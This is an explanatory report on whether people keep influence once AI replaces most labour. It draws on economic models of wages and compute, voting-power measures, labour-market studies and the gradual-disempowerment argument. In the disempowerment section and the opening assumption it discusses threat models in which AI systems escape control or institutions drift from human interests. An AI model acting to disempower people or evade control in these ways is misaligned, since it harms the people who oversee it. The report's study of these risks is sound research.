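# Human influence after advanced AI: working, owning, directing and approving

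## The question and what counts as influence

Economists, political theorists and AI researchers all ask whether people can still change how technology and politics turn out once AI does most intellectual work, and if so, by what means.

Until now, someone who wanted to change the future could invent something, build an organisation or persuade other people. Each of these depends on the person doing something that nobody else would have done as well or as soon. If AI comes to do all of it better, people could still tell AI what to do, or accept or refuse what it proposes. It would be fair to say that humans remain in charge, but it is far from obvious how much influence they would have. A person might achieve more than any lone inventor in history by directing a thousand able assistants, or achieve nothing by signing proposals they cannot assess.

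In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that if cheap machine intelligence pushed wages below subsistence, people would matter "only as actors who make decisions, not as workers who supply their labor". This applied to managers too, because their decisions are also a kind of labour that machines could supply. Christiano was interested in who would then hold the world's capital, which a later section covers. He doesn't specify how much a decision-maker can change, and people who "make decisions" could be doing anything from setting a country's aims to ticking a box.

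Some researchers expect humans to lose their influence little by little without any takeover, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Others expect human influence to last or even grow, because AI would carry out whatever people decide.

### The assumption under test

This report considers labour-replacing AI, meaning AI that does nearly all paid human tasks better or more cheaply than people and broadly does what it is told. Assuming obedience is generous, but it lets us examine the harder question of whether people could lose their influence to machines that work as intended. If AI systems disobeyed and could not be stopped, human influence would plainly be in trouble, and there would be little to analyse.

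Even so, the assumption fits many futures. The philosopher Magnus Vinding observes in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that "dominated by AI" could describe a system with about as much power as an elected government has today, or one limited only by physics. He adds that such a future could arrive over decades or centuries, with power spread across an economy of machines.

AI in late 2026 is still some way from replacing labour, but the gap is shrinking quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with a median human completion time of 11.5 hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent, Fable 5, matched or beat the professional's work on 16.1% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent eight months earlier. That count does not include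 models released since then. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaves out physical labour, work that needs long-term evaluation and work that involves dealing with a client, so even a perfect score would fall short of labour-replacing AI. The market for human freelancers has not closed either. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that demand is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours, though both companies have a commercial interest in that result.

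### Five routes

People change outcomes now by five main routes.

- Work: doing something, such as research, building, writing or organising, that changes what happens.
- Being needed: having others depend on one's cooperation, so that they must take account of the possibility of refusal. Strikes, desertion and tax revolts are the open form. The quiet form is the concession that an employer or a government makes so that nobody strikes.
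- Ownership: deciding what happens to land, machines, money or firms because one holds title to them.
- Directing: choosing the goals, problems and limits that AI then works on, as a manager or a minister does now with staff.
- Approving: accepting or refusing what AI has proposed or produced.

Persuasion is not on the list because an argument changes an outcome only by changing what its listeners do through one of these routes. If the listeners have no route left, persuading them changes nothing. Voting is not listed separately either, because it is the closest thing today to both directing and approving. Electing a government with certain aims resembles directing, and accepting or rejecting a proposal in a referendum resembles approving.

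Labour-replacing AI affects the routes to human influence unevenly. It displaces work almost by definition, which removes much of the need for people. People can still own, direct and approve, at least formally.

Each route can belong to one person or to many acting together, and a group can have influence that none of its members has alone. A factory runs almost as well with one worker absent, but it stops if all of them stay home. A claim that "people" will keep their influence might therefore mean that humanity as a whole could still change course, that a few people could, or that an ordinary person could. Each of these claims needs separate evidence. If three executives directed all the world's AI, the first two would be true and the third false.

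Influence is also separate from welfare, since people could be healthy, rich and content in a world whose course they cannot alter. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count a permanent version of this as one of three existential endpoints, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. In this outcome, humans stay numerous and prosperous but have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and every realistic means of regaining it. The last condition matters most. They note that people hand over decisions all the time while keeping ways to alter the goals, the rules and the authority they have handed over. Delegation alone is therefore no evidence of loss, and one has to show that people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

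### Influence, authority and control

From here on, influence means the difference that a person's or group's choices make to an outcome, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

Under this definition, a person can have influence without intending or welcoming the difference they make, and the difference can be small. An inventor has influence even if her device ends up serving purposes she hates. But the word "otherwise" means that influence is measured against what would have happened without her. If a rival would have published the same discovery a year later, her influence is limited to the effect of having it a year earlier. The same will apply to discoveries that AI would soon have made anyway.

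Control is stronger than influence. A person controls an outcome if they can settle it and keep it settled when others push back. A union that strikes and wins half the raise it asked for has influence without control, and most political influence is of this kind. People could lose control over AI-driven events and still have a good deal of influence over them.

Formal authority is the right to decide, and a person may have it without having any influence. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose, and a country's president "really controls only a small number of the decisions made by the executive branch".

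Their model shows how this happens without anyone breaking a rule. A superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is any good. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, her best move is to accept his proposal. She may overrule him, but she has no reason to, because picking blindly risks a much worse project and his favourite is, on average, good for her too.

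One can use the model to work out how often her involvement matters. Take the simple case in which the two of them prefer the same project with probability α, and suppose that his proposals would go through automatically if she never looked. Her involvement then changes the outcome only if she is informed and he has either found nothing or found something she likes less. The probability of that is

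E × (1 − eα).

With E = 0.1, e = 0.9 and α = 0.8, it comes to 0.028, so she signs everything but changes fewer than three decisions in a hundred. She could change more by refusing projects at random, but not in any direction she has reason to want.

This is the distinction between formal influence, which is the right to decide, and effective influence, which is the ability to change what happens by deciding. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior's effective influence weakens as the information gap between her and her subordinate widens, which happens when she has too many decisions to make or too little time for each.

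The formula gives an odd result, though, when the subordinate is perfectly informed and wants exactly what his superior wants, so that e and α both equal 1. The result is then zero, however well informed she is. She gets exactly what she wants every time, but her involvement makes no difference, which raises the question of whether she has lost anything.

### Being powerful and being lucky

The political philosopher Brian Barry addressed this puzzle in "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?", an article that *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) explains and criticises. Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you do try. Their sum is your chance of success when you try, so two people can succeed equally often with different combinations of luck and decisiveness.

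Barry defines power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one desires, against opposition. An actor has more power if it would still be decisive against a wider range of opposing preferences. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get more of what it wants, but this makes it luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful. This kind of luck can end when the other party's interests change.

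Barry's test settles whether the superior of a perfect subordinate has power or is only lucky. Suppose his preferences drift away from hers. If she is informed, she overrules him and still gets her way, so she was powerful all along but had no occasion to show it. If she is uninformed, she goes on signing and gets what he wants, which means she got her way before only by luck.

The distinction can be hard to apply, however. Keith Dowding, a political scientist who developed Barry's idea, calls owners of capital "systematically lucky" because politicians who need a healthy economy to win elections look after business, so business gets much of what it wants without having to act. Lukes and Haglund reply that the politicians behave this way because of how investors behave. Investors constrain governments "simply by pursuing the normal business of capitalism", whether or not they mean to. They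 add that chance alone cannot explain why outcomes match someone's interests year after year. Comparing Scandinavia with other capitalist countries suggests to them that political choices have a lot to do with how much power capital has.

The objection succeeds on this point, at least against any account on which influence requires trying. If investors would move their money under a different policy, and governments choose policies with that in mind, then investors' choices make a difference to policy. That is influence by the definition above, even if no investor ever contacts a minister. The same is true of workers who never strike because their employer pays enough to prevent it. Barry's distinction still holds for cases like Mexico's as described, in which the outcome would have been the same whatever the lucky party did. But checking whether somebody acted is not enough to tell luck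 from influence. One has to ask what would have happened if they had acted differently, and whether anyone was taking that into account.

### A monarch and a benevolent AI

A monarch who has signed every bill for fifty years could be in at least three different situations. Her ministers may quietly drop any bill she would refuse, in which case she shapes the law without refusing any. Or a refusal may be enough to block a bill, but she happens to agree with the bills and nobody trims them for her sake, so she has effective influence that she has not used. Or a refusal may only bring on a crisis that ends with the bill in force and a new monarch on the throne, in which case her authority is only formal and she can at most cause delay.

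The signatures look the same in all three situations, so we can infer very little about influence from even a long record of them. To tell the situations apart, we would need evidence about drafts that ministers withdrew, or about what happened the last time a monarch refused to sign. This matters for AI because the safeguard people most often propose is to require a human signature.

Suppose a benevolent AI meets a person's wishes without his having to choose, ask or argue. If he wants a quieter street, the AI moves the traffic elsewhere. In Barry's terms, his luck is close to 1, so decisiveness can add almost nothing.

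One might object that his preferences do make a difference to the world, since the AI tracks his wishes and would have given him a livelier street if he had wanted one. Perhaps that is all anybody ever wanted influence for. The objection has some merit. If he can also notice when the AI has misread him, correct it, and make it stop, then he has effective influence that he rarely needs to use, like the monarch whose refusal would take effect. If he can do none of these things, the match between his wishes and the world depends entirely on the AI staying as it is. If its preferences changed, as in Barry's test, he would have no way to resist.

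The long republican tradition in political philosophy holds that dependence of this kind is itself a loss, even if the good treatment never ends. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master can withdraw the kindness. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, compares this ideal of non-domination with a rival proposed by Niko Kolodny, who objects to subordination, or standing as another's inferior. The two disagree about what is wrong with having a master, but Kolodny also links his ideal to freedom in the sense of "having no other individual as master". It is unclear whether an obedient AI is an individual, or has a will, in the sense either view requires. If not, the complaint may apply to whoever set the AI up.

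A benevolent AI can give one man the quiet street he wants, but political decisions often involve conflicting wishes. If some residents of a city want a motorway where others want a park, the AI cannot satisfy both groups, so it needs a rule for weighing their wishes against each other. Anyone who can change that rule has influence, while people who are content with what the AI gives them but cannot change the rule do not.

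### How much influence one person has now

Before we call a future in which the ordinary person cannot change anything a catastrophe, we should ask how much the ordinary person can change today. Voting is a good place to measure this because its rules fix exactly how individual choices add up to a result.

The standard measure is the Banzhaf index, which the geneticist Lionel Penrose had proposed earlier. It is the probability that one vote is decisive if all voters choose between two options independently and at random, with probability one half for each. With an even number n of other voters, a vote decides the result only if the others split exactly in half. *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option* (2008) counts the cases: all 2ⁿ patterns of votes are equally likely, and the number of even splits is the binomial coefficient "n choose n/2". With ten other voters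 that makes 252 patterns out of 1,024, or about one in four. For large n, as *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) explains, Stirling's approximation for factorials reduces the ratio to a simple form:

probability of being decisive ≈ √(2/(πn)).

For a million voters this is about 0.0008, or roughly 1 in 1,250. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so a hundred times as many voters leaves each with a tenth of the influence rather than a hundredth.

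The figure is so large because the calculation treats votes as independent, fair coin tosses. With a million voters, the standard deviation of the vote share would be 0.05 percentage points, and about nineteen elections in twenty would end between 49.9% and 50.1%. Real results vary more because voters respond to the same economy, candidates and news, so their votes tend to shift together.

*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested the coin-toss assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. It found that a voter's chance of being decisive falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of voters. The more general formula is the probability density of the vote share at one half, divided by n. Suppose a forecaster expects an even race among a million voters, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The density at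 one half is then about 8, so a single vote has about a 1 in 125,000 chance of deciding the election, a hundredth of the coin-toss figure. If the forecast is 60 to 40 with the same spread, the chance is about 1 in 930,000.

*Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) reports the argument of the older measure's defenders that *a priori* voting power rests on voters' freedom to choose in any way they want, not on how they actually vote. That seems reasonable for someone drafting a constitution, since the rules ought not to depend on last year's results. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, accordingly distinguish *a priori* from actual voting power. Actual voting power is the right measure for the present question because the forecast-based number estimates what a vote can change, while the coin-toss number describes what the rules allow, which is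 closer to formal influence.

A single vote is very unlikely to decide a large election. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, calculated that an average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, and about 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote was most likely to matter. For 2016, Gelman (2016) put the chance at between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 5 million in several competitive states, and at practically zero in safe states such as Wyoming or Maryland.

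A small chance of casting the decisive vote can still be valuable. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) presents a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that gives a lower bound on this chance. If the distribution of possible vote shares has a single peak, the chance is at least 1/n multiplied by twice the underdog's probability of winning, where n is the number of voters. With a million voters and an underdog who wins one time in ten, that gives at least 1 in 5 million. The bound falls toward zero when the result is almost certain, as it is in presidential elections in California. In a contested race, however, the chance shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the number of people affected by the result grows in proportion to n, so the expected benefit to others from one vote need not shrink.

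The discussion under Gelman's post also includes a good example of individual and collective influence. Al Franken won Minnesota's 2008 Senate race by 312 votes out of about 2.8 million. No single voter decided the race, since Franken would still have won if any one ballot had been removed, but 157 of his voters could have reversed the result by switching sides together.

Technology has no index of this kind, but the position of most individuals looks similar. Vinding argues that people rely on a vast stock of existing tools to design new machines, and that human ingenuity is only one part of the process, though it is used in many places. He borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam: Intel designs each generation of chips with many hundreds of people and with computers that run on the previous generation. Without any one engineer, the chip would presumably still appear, perhaps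 a little later or a little worse. Some people are exceptions, and without them a field would have developed differently for a long time, but they are exceptions among engineers in the way that heads of government are among citizens.

The baseline for judging a future with labour-replacing AI is therefore the influence people have now, which is low for most individuals and high for a few people and for large groups. An American voter whose chance of deciding a presidential election fell from 1 in 60 million to zero would lose only a little. Unusual inventors and organisers could lose more, as could the electorates, unions and professions that can now change an outcome when enough of their members act together.

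## Whether human work keeps its economic value

A union or profession can influence an outcome when its members would be expensive to replace. Labour-replacing AI threatens that influence.

1. AI can do nearly every paid task at least as well as a person.
2. Copying AI is cheap, so employers can buy as much of this work as they want.
3. No employer pays a person more than AI would cost for the same work.
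4. Wages therefore fall towards the cost of AI, and workers lose the bargaining power that rested on being hard to replace.

Step 4 makes a claim about income and a claim about power. The claim about power turns out to be a good deal safer.

### Whether AI can do the work, and at what price

Step 1 is true by definition of labour-replacing AI, but not of today's AI. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, analysed a sample of conversations with it from November 2025. People used Claude for more than 3,000 work tasks, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. About a third of conversations involved computing and mathematics, mostly coding. Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would have taken a person longer. In 52% of conversations users did part of the work themselves, for instance by revising a draft with Claude, and in 45% they handed the task over. Models have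 improved since then, and what people ask of AI is a poor guide to what it could do.

Step 2 depends on the price of computing power, because each copy of an AI needs chips and electricity to run. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that many tasks would cost orders of magnitude more with AI than with people. They cite an estimate, from an analysis of computer vision, that employing people will stay cost-effective for decades even if automation gets 50% cheaper every year. They also doubt that hardware will keep getting cheaper as fast as it did. Microprocessor performance per dollar grew 48% a year in 1994–2004 but 8% a year in 2008–2013, although the parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer.

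Better algorithms can make up for slower chips. According to figures that Thompson and colleagues reproduce, algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. If costs halve every year, a task that now costs a thousand times as much to do with AI as with human labor will cost the same either way in ten years. High prices can keep AI from undercutting human workers for a long time, but they can prevent it permanently only if they stop falling.

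### Comparative advantage

Suppose, then, that AI is better than people at everything and affordable. Economists' standard argument is that people would still have work to do, because leaving them idle is a waste once prices and wages have adjusted to one another. On this argument, people should do the work in which they have a comparative advantage, meaning the work where using them instead of a machine sacrifices the least.

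Suppose an AI can produce 100 analyses or 50 letters in an hour, and a person can produce 1 analysis or 5 letters. The AI gives up two analyses for every letter it writes, while the person gives up only a fifth of an analysis. If she spends her hour on letters, she frees six minutes of AI time, enough for ten more analyses, whereas spending it on analyses would add only one. She therefore contributes more by writing letters, even though the AI writes them ten times as fast.

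She still has a job, but it pays almost nothing and gives her no leverage. If an hour of AI costs $1, each of the AI's letters costs two cents, so nobody will pay her more than ten cents for the five she writes in an hour. If she refuses to work, her employer can replace each hour of her work with six more minutes of AI.

The result changes if computing power is scarce. Suppose there are so few chips that firms bid the price of an AI-hour up to $500. An hour of her letter-writing is then worth up to $50, and a strike by letter-writers would hurt, because replacing them would take AI away from very valuable work.

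Even then, she may earn less than the maximum, which she gets when AI is writing letters too. If AI-hours are so scarce that AI does only analyses, people write all the letters, and competition among them can push the price of a letter below what an AI-written one would cost. The price won't fall below a fifth of an analysis, because she would then switch to analyses. Her hour is therefore worth between a hundredth and a tenth of an AI-hour.

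### Wages tied to computing power

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what this reasoning implies for a whole economy. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the world's computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so unless people or machines do more and more of it, output stalls or the price of that work rises without limit. Possible examples are energy production, logistics and science. The economy can keep growing without any increase in supplementary work, such as hospitality, design or, he suggests, academic economics.

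In the long run, AI takes on all the bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage might seem to leave some of it to people alone. Computing power keeps growing while the number of people is fixed, so an essential task left to people would fall further behind the rest and hold everything up. In the letters example, once there are enough AI-hours, AI does most of the letters as well as the analyses.

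A worker is then worth the computing power she saves:

wage = A × CEU.

A is the output that one more unit of computing power yields. CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the computing power AI would need to replace a worker in the task where replacing her takes the most. The letter-writer saves a tenth of an AI-hour by writing letters and a hundredth by doing analyses, so her CEU is 0.1. People may keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves, but it pays less than this formula gives, because firms would automate it if it paid more.

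Since wages have a ceiling and output grows with computing power, labour's share of income tends to zero. At any time it is at most

human computing power ÷ (human + machine computing power),

where human computing power is the total CEU of all workers. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and all of today's computers together at 10²¹, so machines now match somewhere between a thousand and a million brains. To match eight billion people, computing power would have to grow between 8,000-fold and 8-million-fold. He also cites a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴, which would make the human share negligible. Brain capacity is only a rough stand-in for CEU, though. A pocket calculator does arithmetic with far less computing than a person's brain uses, and if algorithms did the same for other work, labour's share could fall much sooner.

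Workers would not necessarily become poorer. Restrepo shows that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could withdraw from the AI economy, produce things the old way and be better off. But those workers would also need land, energy and materials, and they would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo accepts this but expects AI to expand the supply of these inputs. Thompson and colleagues find the benefit to workers much less certain, partly because wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. Restrepo's proof also covers only total wages, so some workers could lose a great deal even if the total rises.

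Workers' bargaining power depends on what others would lose if work stopped. Suppose an economy's output is the square root of machines times people, √(K × L). With 100 of each, output is 100 and competitive wages total 50. If everyone stops working, output falls to zero. Now suppose machines can do whatever people do, so output is K + L. With 9,900 machines and 100 people, output is 10,000 and wages total 100. Workers earn twice as much as before, but if they all stop working, output falls by only 1%.

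Restrepo's economy shifts in this way, from multiplying human work and computing power to adding them. At present, he writes, "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse". The labour share today greatly understates how much a general strike could reduce output, but in his long run a strike could reduce output by at most the labour share. The next section discusses what that loss of leverage would mean for governments and other institutions.

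Scientists would lose influence in the same way. In an extension of the model, the level of technology depends on the combined research effort of people and machines, raised to the power 1/β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose β is 2 and human scientists supply 1% of the effort. If they all quit, the level of technology would end up about 0.5% lower than otherwise. If technology improves by 10% a year, that is a delay of less than three weeks. Human scientists could matter more if they chose different problems than machines would, but the model doesn't include this possibility.

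How wages change as automation proceeds depends on whether chips or algorithms are the bottleneck. If AI can do the work but chips are scarce, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If chips are plentiful but the algorithms are missing, firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how, and wages can jump up or down. Workers whose tasks still resist automation may earn a large premium, which they lose when the last of those tasks is automated. High pay in an occupation today is therefore weak evidence that the pay will last.

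### Tasks that hold back the rest

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, also treat the economy as a collection of tasks, but they emphasise how poorly one task substitutes for another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another, and they set it at 0.3. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even unlimited amounts of all the others can't make up for a shortage of one. Economists call such tasks weak links. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, connects the idea to Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger.

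Suppose AI made some tasks free and unlimited. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP today, GDP would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of GDP, so if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5, unlimited free software would make the economy about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at roughly a third of GDP, and making all of it free would raise GDP by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3. The gain depends heavily on σ, and at 0.75 GDP would more than triple. Small effects do have a precedent. Conversable Economist reports from an article by Jones that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year.

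Weak links benefit the people who do those tasks. If machines never learn 5% of tasks and do the other 95% without limit, output at σ = 0.3 rises to about 3.6 times its former level and then grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks. Capital's share of income falls towards zero and labour gets nearly all of it, because the machines' output is so abundant that nobody pays much for it. Workers would also have enormous leverage, since a strike in the remaining tasks would halt all production. In this model any worker can move to those tasks, so all workers gain. If only surgeons or electricians could do them, they would have the income and the leverage, and everyone else would be in much the same position as the workers Restrepo describes.

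### The assumption on which the models part

Labour's share of income falls to zero in Restrepo's model but can rise to 100% in Jones and Tonetti's. The models differ on whether some essential task will always remain beyond machines. Restrepo assumes that none will. Even where a human touch matters, as in therapy, he thinks enough computing power could make up for its absence. Jones and Tonetti consider several possibilities. If machines learn every task in finite time, all income goes to capital, as in Restrepo's model. If the tasks left to people dwindle but never quite run out, capital's share settles at around 36%.

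For labour to keep a large share of income, at least one task has to be both essential to growth and impossible for AI at any price. If AI could do the task, even at great expense, that expense would limit how high wages could rise. If the economy could grow without a task that only humans can do, the people who do it might earn a living but would have no leverage over everyone else. Thompson and colleagues use the example of athletes, whom machines can't replace because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. They show that output could still grow without limit as long as AI can do enough of the other work.

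Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. They say people seem likely to keep doing these things for at least several decades. That is plausible, but for labour to keep a large share of income in the long run, such work must never be automated. Building a robot electrician is a hard engineering problem, but there is no obvious reason to think it can't be solved. Work that people value because a person does it is a better candidate for staying human permanently, though much of it looks supplementary.

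Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Deciding these things is essential work, but it stays with people only while they do it better than AI or insist on doing it anyway.

The weak-link model makes a better case about timing. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that economists forecast modest growth and AI researchers forecast much more mainly because they differ in how seriously they take weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of AI as a continuation of past automation, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would explode before 2060 unless people still had to do some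 essential tasks.

These simulations rest on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti, who call their numbers preliminary, estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT how far machines had taken over each task in different years. They estimate that machines in the private business sector have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, that lower bound drops to 0.1 percentage points. The slow path is a reasonable guess, but its date is too uncertain to rely on.

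### Evidence from software and young workers

Programming is a good place to look for weak links because AI has changed it so much. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records of AI tool use by more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared developers who took up a tool with similar developers, before and after adoption. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't increase.

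Demirer and colleagues read this as evidence of human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. That is close to the 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's model, though the two numbers measure different things. The gap between commits and releases fits the weak-link account well. The flat usage is harder to interpret, because people have limited time for apps, and a shortage of users' attention gives developers no bargaining power. An agent can also make more commits by saving its work more often, without producing more software.

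The elasticity describes how AI and people divided the work when the data were collected. If people are still needed to review, test and release code, they are a weak link now, but AI may later learn those steps. Restrepo's model also includes workers whose scarce skills limit production until AI can replace them. The study therefore supports the claim that human effort still limits output, but doesn't show whether it will continue to.

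In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job loss. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The figure compares two groups, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs.

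Researchers dispute whether AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) accept that young workers in these fields are struggling but call the AI explanation "flawed". They were responding to an earlier version of the study, in which the gap was 16%, and it has widened since. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. These findings make it less likely that the gap is a quirk of the ADP data, but the timing is a problem for the AI explanation, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022 and few firms could have reorganised their hiring around it by the end of that year.

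Even if AI is responsible, the pattern fits both models. Beginners tend to do the more routine parts of a job, so AI can replace them first, while experienced colleagues do the parts that still limit how much gets done. On the weak-link view, those colleagues could stay valuable for a long time. On Restrepo's view, their premium lasts until AI learns their remaining tasks. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls early findings of this kind weak signals, since earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data. Waiting may not settle the matter either, because in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the paths with and without permanent human tasks are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

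More informative evidence would come from an occupation in which AI takes over the step that used to slow down the rest of the work. If AI learned to review and release software reliably, for example, developers might move to another scarce task and earn as much as before, as would happen if the economy still had weak links. If they had no such task to move to, their pay would fall towards the cost of the AI that replaced them.

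## Whether institutions serve people they do not need

If a general strike would cost the economy almost nothing, as in the long run Restrepo describes, employers can ignore their workers. Governments might then listen to people less too. They rely on people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and have often made concessions to keep them doing so.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this reliance does much to keep institutions on people's side. If AI removes it, they expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any takeover. Their argument consists of six claims:

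1. Economies, states and cultures now serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep them doing so: people's explicit choices, such as votes and purchases, and the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
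5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If enough of them fail together, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

Claim 2 distinguishes explicit control, which people exercise when they vote or choose what to buy, from implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work and cooperation. A government may fund schools because parents would otherwise vote it out, which is explicit control, or because factories and tax offices need staff who can read, which is implicit alignment. A dictator might fund schools for the second reason too. Most democratic governments have had both motives at once, so it is hard to say how well explicit control would work by itself.

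Claim 3 needs the most support. Implicit alignment clearly fades if AI does the work, but it is less clear why votes should matter less, since an unemployed person's ballot counts as much as anyone else's. The claim also depends on the premise that governments respect votes partly because voters could make trouble if ignored.

Claim 6 covers outcomes of very different severity. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may live better than ever. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need, and Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm. Neglect alone could cause relative disempowerment, but absolute disempowerment also requires somebody or something that wants the land, energy and materials people live on and is able to take them.

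### How losses in one system could spread to others

People who earn less can buy less, so firms pay less attention to what they want. Governments lose revenue from wages as well. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, reproduce a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

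(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to the tax. With ε at 0.5, the limit is 46% of GDP if labour earns 60% of income, and just under 5% if labour earns 5%. In the second case, the government would have to get most of its revenue from whoever owns the AI.

Those owners could spend some of their profits on lobbying, and a government that depended on them for revenue might write rules that increased the owners' profits further. AI would also produce more of what people read and watch, which could change what people want from firms and governments (a later section covers this).

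Kulveit complains that people tend to answer the argument one system at a time. Economists expect the state to redistribute income, while people who study the state expect democratic culture to keep the state accountable. A commenter on his essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* says each specialist mistakenly assumes that somebody else's system will solve the problem. The complaint is fair, because a government can't remedy the loss of wages if that loss also makes it stop caring about its citizens.

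Even so, claim 5 does not imply a collapse. Suppose automation directly reduces people's influence over the economy by 10 points, and each point lost in either the economy or the state leads to a loss of half a point in the other. The total losses would then settle at about 13 points in the economy and 7 in the state. If each point lost in one led to a full point lost in the other, the losses would continue until no influence remained. Nobody has measured these links, so the argument establishes only that losses could amplify one another.

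The links between the three systems could also work in people's favour. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper by Kulveit's group, asks why the systems wouldn't keep each other on course, given that they start out serving people fairly well. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that the group's paper includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out organised resistance. It also objects that the paper treats the whole world as moving together, though the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI quite differently.

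### Why elites shared the vote

During the nineteenth century, most Western societies extended the right to vote, and unprecedented redistribution followed. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites did this to prevent unrest and revolution. Their account has to explain why elites shared power instead of just redistributing money.

Elites gave the poor the vote because a promise of money was not credible. Suppose the poor can threaten a revolution in one year out of ten, and redistribution is worth 10 a year to them. Elites who keep power will redistribute in the dangerous year and stop when the danger passes, so their promise is worth about 1 a year on average. If a revolution would bring the poor 5 a year after subtracting their losses, they will reject the promise. They will accept the vote instead, because it lets them insist on redistribution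 in quiet years too. But suppose the poor can threaten revolution in eight years out of ten. The promise is then worth about 8 a year, which is more than a revolution would bring, so elites can keep the vote to themselves.

In this account, the poor get what they want because they can revolt, whether or not anybody needs their work. This matters for AI because people who lost their jobs to it could still revolt. But a revolt's success depends heavily on whether soldiers will shoot at the crowd, and AI could also change that.

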